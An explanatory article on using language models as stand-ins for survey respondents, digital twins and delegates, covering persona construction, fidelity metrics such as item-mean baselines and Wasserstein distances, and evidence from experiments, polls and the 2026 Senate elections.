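# Language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers: fidelity, hallucination and structured reasoning

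## What a language-model stand-in is and how one is built

A language-model stand-in is a language model whose output takes the place of a person's answer, judgement or choice. Survey researchers use stand-ins to estimate how a population would fill in a questionnaire. Companies use them to try out products and advertisements before they pay for interviews, and some computer scientists want them to represent absent people in group decisions. The practice took shape in 2022 and soon became a business. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the firms that market synthetic participants or panels.

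### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token, meaning a word or part of a word, is to come next in a text. Mathematically, it is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), in which each x is a token. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come" the word "home" is probable and "bananas" is not, and that replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the two. To produce a sentence, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the program takes the most probable token nearly every time, so the same input gives nearly the same output. Higher values make the program more likely to choose less probable tokens.

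The prompt is the text that a user supplies, and the persona is the part of it that describes the person. Unless a developer has trained the model further on that person's data, information about them can enter only through the prompt. Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model receives at once, and every model has a maximum. Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* that past this maximum, some of the earlier words drop out and no longer affect the output. Personas vary widely in size. A few demographic facts take up dozens of tokens. In *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used personas containing a person's answers to 500 questions, and their prompts ran to more than 37,000 tokens even with only two new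 questions added.

Many current models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On that two-question survey, GPT-5-mini, which reasons first, produced 679 output tokens per simulated person, compared with 132 for GPT-4o-mini, which does not. A reasoning template organizes this reasoning into fixed steps or fields to complete before the answer.

A hallucination is output that the supplied material or the facts do not support. If a persona describes a retired man and the model, answering as him, mentions his shift at work tomorrow, that is a hallucination because it contradicts the persona. Fabrication is a narrower fault, in which the model invents an answer about something its input does not contain. For example, when asked which car the man drives, it might answer "a blue Škoda" although the persona does not mention cars. A stand-in is supposed to go beyond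 its record, so an answer is not a fabrication merely because the persona does not state it. If the persona says the man values tradition, the model has some support for predicting that he will probably favour keeping the village church open, but it has no support for the Škoda.

### Three jobs

Stand-ins do three different jobs, according to what they replace.

A simulated respondent replaces a member of a survey sample. The persona describes a kind of person, the model answers as someone of that kind, and many such answers form a silicon sample. Researchers study the sample as a whole, looking at its averages, its spread and the relations between answers. Argyle and colleagues built each persona from a real survey participant but did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual.

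A digital twin stands in for a particular person and should answer as that person would. The default collection on ExploraTwin comes from 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. Other researchers start from interviews, as in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), where 1,052 Americans each gave a two-hour interview. A twin's persona can look identical to an invented one, so Venkat and colleagues require every collection in their data format to declare whether its personas describe real individuals, blends of several people, or invented people.

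A delegate takes over a person's authority to interpret, bargain, vote or decide. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define representation as making an absent person's preferences present in a process through a proxy. In their test case, three to five people write opinions on a political question, a mediating model drafts a consensus statement, and the model revises the draft after the people criticise it. A delegate would write one participant's opinion and critique. Jarrett and colleagues judge the delegate by whether the process reaches outcomes of the same expected value to the participants when the delegate replaces the person. They argue against judging it by how closely it copies the person's wording, because differences of style may not matter at all, while a small difference of substance can grow over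 several rounds.

Delegates also carry a risk that a survey does not. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on models that take part in politics for citizens, points out that attackers could craft inputs to change how a delegate behaves and thereby change the collective result.

### Where the idea came from

Three works that appeared between August 2022 and January 2023 set the pattern. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contained many biases rather than the single, pervasive flaw that critics had usually seen in language models. They argued that each bias resembled the outlook of some group and that a suitable persona could call up the right one. They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four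 criteria for it: readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text; they should be able to infer the persona from the answers; the answers should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content; and the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

Their method, silicon sampling, also addresses the problem that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the public. The researcher takes only P(V | B), the probability of a vote V given a personal background B, from the model, and takes P(B), the distribution of backgrounds, from a representative survey. Averaging P(V | B) over P(B) gives an estimate for the population. This correction works only if the model's P(V | B) is accurate, because reweighting the backgrounds cannot fix errors in it.

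In their first study, GPT-3 received the backgrounds of 2,107 Americans and, for each person, listed four words to describe each main political party. For a young, upper-class, strongly Republican white man, it described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human-written ones. This is good evidence that GPT-3's lists were plausible, though a plausible list may not resemble what the matching person wrote.

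Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) studied behaviour rather than opinions in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They reran classic experiments on simulated participants who differed only in title and surname, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 people in Milgram's original. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of such famous studies, so Aher and colleagues also wrote new scenarios.

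In economics, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) coined the name *Homo silicus* in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* for an artificial agent that a researcher gives preferences and information to see how it behaves. The name plays on the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. One of their examples uses a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In the original survey, 82% of respondents called the increase unfair. Horton and colleagues varied the new price and gave GPT-4 six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian. The agents judged larger increases more harshly, and left-leaning agents were the harshest. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were the same, which one would hardly expect from 100 real socialists or libertarians. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in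 the company behind their simulation software, compare the method to economic theory and hold that its results still need confirmation from human data.

### From human data to a coded answer

The same steps recur in most of this work. An invented prompt shows what the model receives:

> Answer as the person described here. Age: 58. Gender: male. Lives in: a village. Main activity: retired, formerly a bus driver. Household income: just coping. Following traditions: very much like me.
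>
> How much do you trust your local council? Choose one: not at all; a little; a fair amount; a great deal. Return only the chosen option.

A model might return "A little", which a script then stores as 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Building a stand-in starts with choosing whose records to use and which facts to take from them. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. They took 31 attributes of each person: country, nine facts about circumstances and 21 statements of personal values. They left 15 attitude questions out of the persona so that they could check the stand-in's answers against the person's real ones. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead infers its profiles from behavioural data and gives each guessed demographic trait a confidence score.

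Next, the builder turns the data into persona text, which can lose or distort information. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person sentences that called anyone aged 40 to 60 "old" and anyone with an income under $15,000 "very poor". Suchecki and Florès listed the survey's own labels because a model-written description might make a person seem more coherent than they are. But about a third of their personas had "Not applicable" beside a question about ever having had children at home. The survey's routing assigned that label to people who were currently living with children, which the model had no way to infer. ExploraTwin lets the builder use the full record, a one-paragraph summary or demographics alone.

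The question comes next, and it must put into words what a person filling in an online form does automatically, such as dragging a slider or skipping a page. The builder also decides how many questions to put in each request. Suchecki and Florès sent one question per request so that no answer could influence another, while Venkat and colleagues sent a whole questionnaire in one request unless later questions depended on earlier replies.

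The builder then chooses a model and sets its temperature or, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning it may do. Providers do not always let users change these settings. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero but could not set a temperature for GPT-5-mini.

A parser converts the reply into data. Suchecki and Florès's script looked for an exact match with an answer option, then a match after removing a leading number, then an unmistakable shortened form, and recorded anything else as missing. It matched all but 18 of Gemini's 210,000 answers. Researchers can instead use the probabilities the model assigns to different words. To estimate the probability of a vote for Donald Trump, Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump" and their variants in upper and lower case, then rescaled the candidates' totals to sum to one.

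A twin's answer can be readable but belong to a different question. In one of Venkat and colleagues' experiments, roughly 50 of 300 twins mixed up their answers to a run of four questions, giving a number meant for a later question as the answer to an earlier yes-or-no question.

The last step is to decide how to aggregate the responses. For a silicon sample, the builder chooses how to weight and combine the respondents, and for any stand-in, whether to query the model once or several times. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) recommends repeated runs, which show how stable the output is. Averaging over people makes sense for a population estimate, but it would remove the individual differences that a digital twin is meant to capture.

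These seemingly minor decisions can determine the result. Cummins repeated a later study by Argyle and colleagues, which had asked whether GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations among survey items such as age, churchgoing and party. Using 500 of the original respondents, Cummins tried 66 defensible combinations of model, temperature, prompt style and persona content. Among the 53 that gave usable output, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from .23 to .84, compared with .72 in the original study. A single success or failure is therefore evidence about one configuration on one task, and rather weak evidence about language models in general.

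### Why people want stand-ins

The most obvious attractions of stand-ins are cost and speed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) contrasts surveys that take months and cost thousands of dollars with simulations that take minutes. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 to generate the data for their party-description study. Venkat and colleagues reran 19 experiments with 300 twins each for $60.49, or about 1.1 cents per completed questionnaire.

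At such prices, pilot studies cost almost nothing. Horton and colleagues suggest using simulations to test whether results depend on a question's exact wording, to explore many versions of a scenario and to plan sample sizes before recruiting anyone. Aher and colleagues suggest simulating experiments that would be unethical or dangerous to run with people, such as comparing what to say to someone who is suicidal. Delegates could instead let citizens express finer preferences than an occasional vote allows.

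Researchers also hope to learn about groups that are hard to reach or too vulnerable to question repeatedly. This motive is the least secure, because Cummins argues that a silicon sample needs at least some human data to check it against, and such data are scarcest for these groups. Checking also reduces the savings. Chen and colleagues describe product teams that rank features by simulated opinion and marketers who use it to estimate demand. A systematic error in the stand-ins would directly bias those decisions.

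### Correct answers and human-like answers

Researchers disagree about what would justify replacing a participant with a model. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) distinguishes trustful positions, under which a simulation is acceptable if its output matches human behaviour, from distrustful ones, which also require evidence about the processing inside the model. Someone who judges a simulation only by its output still has to decide whether that output should match the truth or the person's behaviour.

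Aher and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences that mislead the reader. "The old man the boat" is grammatical, because "the old" are old people and "man" is the verb, but many readers take it for a mistake. A model prompted to classify the sentence should answer that it is grammatical but looks wrong, while for a model prompted to give what Ms. Olson said when she saw it, the better answer may well be "ungrammatical".

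The two aims conflicted sharply when Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions. Real people's guesses vary widely, but with the newest models of the time, including GPT-4, the median simulated answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most simulated participants knew, for example, that aluminium melts at 660 °C. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from the additional training that makes models more truthful. A tutoring program that relied on such simulated pupils would badly overestimate what real pupils know.

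The stand-in's job determines which aim matters. A simulated respondent in a survey of public knowledge has to make the same mistakes as the public. A delegate reading a tenancy agreement should get the notice period right, even if the tenant would have misread it, and then weigh a move as the tenant would. For a digital twin, the two aims can require different answers to the same question. If the record shows that a woman rated her trust in strangers at 3 out of 10, then 3 is the correct report of the record, but she might say 5 if asked again next month.

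## How closeness to human answers is measured

The first version of the study that interviewed 1,052 Americans reported an accuracy of 85% for its digital twins. That does not mean the twins gave the person's answer 85 times in 100. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, a later version of the study, left out 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions and arrived at 83%. Their twins chose the same option as the person on 65.67% of the questions. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers on 79.53%. The reported figure is the ratio of the two:

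normalised accuracy = accuracy of the twin ÷ test-retest consistency of the person

The division is reasonable because people are inconsistent, and it would be unfair to penalize a twin for changes in answers that the person could not have predicted either. But even random guessing scores well above zero. The questions had 3.31 options on average, so guessing would match about 30% of the answers, or 38% after the division. Twins built from only age, gender, race and political ideology reached 74%, so most of the 83% was available without any interview.

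In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined twins built from Twin-2K-500, the public set of survey records from 2,058 Americans that ExploraTwin also uses. The twins reached 89.0% of test-retest accuracy. A predictor that gave the item mean (the average human answer to the question) for every person reached 92.6%, so a score near 90% is possible without any information about the individual.

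### Four levels of fidelity

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the stand-ins' average answer to each question to equal the human average. Distributional fidelity also requires the spread and shape of their answers to match those of human answers. Individual fidelity requires each stand-in's answers to match those of the person it represents.

Research on silicon samples adds a fourth level, the combination of answers each respondent gives. A sample can contain the right shares of people without a driving licence and people who drive to work, and still include many who drive to work without a licence.

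The level of fidelity a study needs depends on its purpose. Estimating average support for a tax requires only accurate item means, while estimating how many people strongly oppose it requires accurate distributions. Finding out whether the opponents are also the people who distrust the government requires accurate combinations of answers. A digital twin requires accurate answers for each individual, and if all of those were right, the means, distributions and combinations would be right too.

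### The item-mean baseline in a small example

Suppose four people rate their trust in doctors, the local council and advertisements, in that order, from 0 to 10. The mean ratings for the three items are 8, 5 and 2. The table compares the four people's answers with three invented sets of predictions.

| | Real answers | Item-mean baseline | One point too high | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
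| Anna | 9, 6, 3 | 8, 5, 2 | 10, 7, 4 | 9, 4, 2 |
| Boris | 7, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 7, 6, 2 |
| Clara | 9, 4, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 10, 5, 3 | 7, 4, 1 |
| Deniz | 7, 6, 2 | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 7, 3 | 9, 6, 3 |
| Average error in points | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation across people, for each question | – | none (no variation) | 1 | 0 |

The item-mean baseline has the smallest error, but it gives all four people the same predictions, so it cannot distinguish Anna from Boris. Its error on any answer is the distance between that answer and the item mean, which is small when people mostly agree. The predictions that are one point too high have a larger error but put the four people in the right order on every question.

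In the last column, each person has someone else's real answers. Anna has Clara's, Clara has Boris's, Boris has Deniz's and Deniz has Anna's. Shuffling preserves item-mean and distributional fidelity, because each of the three questions still has the same set of answers and therefore the correct mean and distribution. But it destroys individual fidelity, because the predictions are no longer related to the people. So no test of means or distributions can show that a twin resembles its person.

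The baseline is a fair check on what a score means, because it shows how high a predictor can score with no information about the person. It is an unfair comparison for choosing a forecasting tool, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the language model never receives and a company simulating a new survey would not have. Jia and colleagues, whose study of digital personas Ahn and colleagues discuss, left such baselines out for this reason. Ahn and colleagues excluded each person's own answer from the mean used to predict it, whereas the means in the small table include it.

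### Comparing averages and distributions

The simplest comparison of averages is the difference between the stand-ins' mean and the human mean. Because questions use different scales, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, divided this difference by the standard deviation of the human answers, a measure of their spread. Their twins' mean differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. They calculated that this is roughly the error one would expect from asking only ten real people.

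The crudest way to compare distributions is to check whether the model's most probable option is also the most popular human answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) notes that this check ignores the rest of the distribution. Total variation distance uses all the options. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, or equivalently the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the distributions equal. But it ignores the order of the options. In an example from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), every human answers "A great deal". The total variation distance is then the same for a model that always answers "A fair amount" as for one that always answers "Not at all".

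They therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other, when moving everyone's answer by one option costs one step. For N ordered options it is

W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

where F_P(k) is the share of answers in distribution P at option k or below. In the example above, if the options run from "Not at all" through "A little" to "A great deal", the first model is one step away from the humans and the second is three steps away. Santurkar and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance, N − 1, subtract the result from 1 and average over questions, so that 1 means a perfect match. They compare refusals to answer separately, since a refusal has no place in the order.

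This score is also hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Suppose 10% of people trust their council not at all, 40% a little, 40% a fair amount and 10% a great deal, while a silicon sample splits evenly between the two middle options. The averages are equal. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.2 steps, so the score is 0.93, although the sample contains nobody at either extreme. The ratio of standard deviations shows the difference more clearly here, because the simulated answers have only 62% of the human spread. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues computed the same score between pairs of human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

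A related measure, the 2-Wasserstein distance, shows where a mismatch lies. Its square splits exactly into three parts:

W₂² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)² + 2σ_Pσ_Q(1 − ρ)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and ρ measures how similar the two distributions are in shape, apart from location and spread. The terms give the error in location, spread and shape. Across the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the median share of error due to shape ranged from 29% to 60%. Shifting and rescaling a silicon sample's answers to match the human mean and spread would not remove that part of the error.

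### Comparing individual answers

Let zₚᵢ be person p's answer to question i and ẑₚᵢ the stand-in's prediction. The mean absolute error over n pairs of answers and predictions is

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ẑₚᵢ − zₚᵢ|

Many studies calculate accuracy by dividing the absolute difference between the person's answer and the model's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model simulating them answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. For options without an order, accuracy is the share of exact matches.

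Even uninformed predictions can score high on the first kind of accuracy. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always predicting the midpoint would score 0.75, because the average answer would lie a quarter of the range away. In 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 0.629, and a model that received the question but no information about the person scored 0.734. A twin with an accuracy of 0.75 would look respectable but barely improve on that model.

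Correlation answers a different question, namely whether people who answer higher than others also have higher predictions. For question i it is

rᵢ = cov(zᵢ, ẑᵢ) ÷ (sd(zᵢ) × sd(ẑᵢ))

where the covariance and standard deviations run over people. Giving everyone the same prediction cannot raise this figure, because a constant does not vary with anything. When a set of predictions had no variation, Peng and colleagues recorded the correlation as zero.

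Some studies instead compute the correlation across questions for one person. A predictor can score well on this measure without using any information about that person, because nearly everyone, for example, trusts doctors more than advertisements. In the small table, the item-mean baseline correlates at .94 or higher with each of the four people across the three questions. In real data from Peng and colleagues' studies, Ahn and colleagues found that a person's answers correlated at .350 on average with the twin's answers and at .415 with the averages of everybody else.

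Digital twins that do well on one measure can do poorly on another. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and correlations across questions were medium to large. But correlations across people were mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

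Correlation is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores whether the answers are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. Similarly, in the real data for this question, full records raised the correlation from .105 to .555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The better ordering could help a firm decide whom to approach first, but a clinic that refers everyone above a fixed score could still refer the wrong people.

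An average error can also hide poor predictions for people with extreme scores, because most people score near the middle. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. The researchers measured the error separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores on each trait. They compared it with the error from using values drawn from the general population, and with the error of the same models without any posts. The models did better for people near the middle. For people at the extremes, they often stayed close to central values or did well at one end and poorly at the other.

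Zhang and Ma measure the same pull towards the middle with a single number, the slope of a line relating the prediction error to the person's real answer. If the error is the prediction minus the answer, perfect predictions give a slope of 0. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives a slope of −1, because each extra point in the answer lowers the error by one point. The slopes were negative throughout their decision tasks.

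Ahn and colleagues combine many questions into one measure of individual fidelity. They convert all answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the human item mean z̄ᵢ from both the answer and the prediction:

dₚᵢ = zₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ  and  d̂ₚᵢ = ẑₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ

They then correlate the two sets of deviations over all pairs of people and questions, and square the result. They call this squared correlation, computed after removing item means, de-meaned R². It runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in people's deviations that a straight-line function of the predicted deviations can account for. In the small table, the shuffled answers score 0 and the predictions that are one point too high score 1, so a perfect score does not require correct values. Squaring also removes the sign, so predictions that consistently put people on the wrong side of the average would score well. Reports should therefore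 give the direction of the correlation too.

Shuffling predictions among participants in the same study tests whether a low score reflects any personal information. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the predictions for Peng and colleagues' participants. The score fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the twins did carry a little information about the people they represented.

### What a single answer contains

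An individual score may be low because the stand-in did not capture something about the person, or because the answer depended partly on momentary factors that no model could have predicted. To separate these causes, Ahn and colleagues divide an answer into parts.

An answer is the item mean plus the person's deviation from it. The deviation consists of a stable signal, which the person would show again on another occasion, and noise, which changes. The stable signal in turn consists of a person signal, meaning how high or low someone answers on average across all questions, and a person-by-item signal, meaning whatever is particular to this person on this question. Without some minor terms for shifts between occasions, the model is

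zₚᵢₜ = mᵢ + θₚ + γₚᵢ + εₚᵢₜ

where t is the occasion, mᵢ the item mean, θₚ the person signal, γₚᵢ the person-by-item signal and ε the noise.

In the small table, Anna is one point above the mean on every item. If that pattern held across more questions, it would be a person signal, and a stand-in could learn from almost any sample of her answers that she is trusting. Clara is one point above the mean on doctors, one below on the council and exactly average on advertisements. Her deviations cancel out, so her general level of trust doesn't help predict her answers. She differs from other people in the person-by-item part. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A persona can help predict those tastes only if it includes something relevant to music or food, which is one possible reason why adding more general facts about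 a person may not help much.

A single round of answers cannot show which deviations are stable. If Clara rated doctors at 8 the next month, her extra point might have been noise. Researchers therefore need the same people to answer the same questions at least twice. Even then they estimate how much of the variation each part accounts for across many people, and do not dissect one person's answer. The stable share of the variation is

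stable share = (σ²_θ + σ²_γ) ÷ (σ²_θ + σ²_γ + σ²_ε)

The highest de-meaned R² that any predictor could reach equals the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions. In Twin-2K-500 this ceiling was 61%, and most of it was person-by-item signal.

By the same reasoning, test-retest consistency is a useful reference point but not an upper limit on accuracy, so a normalised accuracy of 100% is not perfection. A person's earlier answer predicts the later one imperfectly because it also contains noise. With a correlation of .612 between occasions, the earlier answers account for .612², or about 37%, of the variation in the later ones, while perfect knowledge of the stable signal would account for 61%. A stand-in could therefore, in principle, predict people's later answers better than their own earlier answers do.

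### Combinations of answers

The shuffled column of the small table kept each set of three answers together, so it lost only the link to the right person. Shuffling each question separately would also have broken up the combinations of answers, while preserving the distribution for each question. A silicon sample's answers can therefore fit together even when they are matched to the wrong people.

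The usual check, as in Cummins's test, compares the associations between questions in the human and simulated data. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that simulated people answered far more consistently than real ones. Among 171 pairs of opinion questions, the median correlation strength was .127 for humans, .476 for Claude Opus 5 and .696 for Llama-3.3-70B. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. One of its examples is a simulation that exaggerated how closely belief in misinformation is associated with the intention to share it. A campaign based on that result would put too much effort into changing beliefs.

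Simulated respondents can score well on a correlation measure without resembling real people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) built a generator that draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question, so its answers to different questions are unrelated. An aggregate correlation measure gave it about the same score as one half of the human sample gets when compared with the other half. This is probably because most survey answers correlate only weakly, so a generator with no correlations is not far off on average. Kumagae and Kaneko instead compare whole respondents with a measure they call the respondent coverage gap, based on the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one.

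### What published studies tested

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers from 2023 onwards that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that used models to predict human answers and broadly supported the practice. They recorded the highest level of fidelity that each of the 52 tested. For 35 papers this was the average answer to each question, and for 11 it was the distribution of answers. Just 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

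These counts leave out 16 critical papers, including Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, so they describe what supporters of the method checked, not what the whole field knows. The item-mean category also includes comparisons of group percentages and studies that matched only one answer per person. Papers count toward a level if they tested it, even if the model did poorly. For example, in one of the 11 papers on distributions, by Cui and colleagues, the standard deviations of GPT-4's answers were 44.8% below the human ones.

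All six papers on individual answers averaged an error or an agreement rate over the answers, and none compared the result with the item-mean baseline, which predicts the sample average for everyone. The newest version of the interview study, by Park and colleagues, has since made that comparison for some of its tests. On five economic games, with choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline had a mean absolute error of 0.28. The simulations, which were given anything from demographics alone to interviews and surveys together, had errors between 0.27 and 0.29.

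## Standing in for a population

The most favourable results for simulated respondents come from experiments. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text and measure the difference between the groups' average answers, called the treatment effect. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans in advance, so the archive probably contains few chance findings picked out afterwards.

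The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of people together with the texts and questions from each experiment, then calculated treatment effects from the simulated answers. These correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of .85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects. Memorization cannot explain all of this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff.

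Experiments are in one respect an easier test than polls, because an error shared by both groups cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. Suppose 40% of people who read nothing support a carbon tax, compared with 46% of those who read an argument for it. If a silicon sample gives 55% and 61%, both levels are wrong by 15 points, but the six-point effect is exactly right. A poll has no second number to subtract, so the error would remain.

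The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. The correlation is unaffected by this error, since doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The error may not matter when choosing the most promising of several messages, but it does when planning a study, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. A researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

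Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which are large experiments comparing many interventions at once. Correlations across their 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This is a good reason to use simulations alongside expert judgement when choosing what to test. But people could also misuse these predictions. GPT-4 may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages, but it could help someone identify which existing posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine.

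Results were more mixed in *Can AI replace human subjects?* (2024), in which GPT-4 took the place of participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76.0% of 618 main effects, but only 47.0% of 138 interaction effects, in which the influence of one factor depends on another. Where the original study had found no significant effect, the simulation produced one 71.6% of the time. Some of those original studies may have missed real effects, but probably not that many. The narrow spread of simulated answers probably contributes, because when answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference between groups passes a significance test. Simulated participants therefore seem better for ranking treatments than for showing whether a treatment works.

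### Tests against polls and elections

The record is weaker for polls, which measure levels of opinion. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of human respondents and would lose business if simulated ones worked. Its reports describe their methods in enough detail for readers to judge them, but the company chose which questions to test and how to present the failures.

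In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe four Verasight experiments. In the last, they tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could, called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census records. These records contain no political attitudes, so the researchers used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to fill in each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. For example, it might give someone a 65% chance of approving of President Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of answering "don't know". Verasight calls these simulated people digital twins, although none corresponds to a known individual with a full record.

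THESEUS's estimates of the share of people choosing each answer were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error was 2.1 points for Trump's approval rating and 1.8 for the generic ballot, a question about which party's candidate people would support for Congress. It rose to 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, D.C., 11.0 on the federal budget and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela.

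Even a real poll would not match the reference figures exactly, so Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from the human data and measured how far each sample's results were from those of the full dataset. THESEUS's error was close to this sampling error on approval and the generic ballot, but not on tariffs, high-skilled immigration and several other political questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because random sampling was not the main source of error.

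Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the total error to the filled-in attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That division is rough, since errors from two sources can cancel or reinforce each other. But it suggests that a company with real records of people's party and past vote could do better than THESEUS did.

Errors were even larger on questions outside politics. In an earlier experiment, Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 people answering 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 points. The two experiments used different methods, so the topic may not account for the whole difference.

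All of these comparisons used surveys that had already taken place. Elections are a stricter test because a forecast made beforehand cannot draw on the result. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), the same three researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol five weeks before election day to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 competitive states. They measured the error in the predicted margin between the two main parties.

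| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more heavily. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses across races. Removing the lean leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls, so more than half of the gap comes from a lean shared across the races. Fourteen races on one night, scored against preliminary returns, cannot establish how much worse the method is in general, but they are evidence against the idea that it can replace polling, especially since GPT-6-sol's training data may have included earlier human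 polls of the same races.

A report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, also concluded that synthetic opinion surveys do a poor job of estimating the public mood (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith et al., 2026). Pew is itself committed to the view that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.

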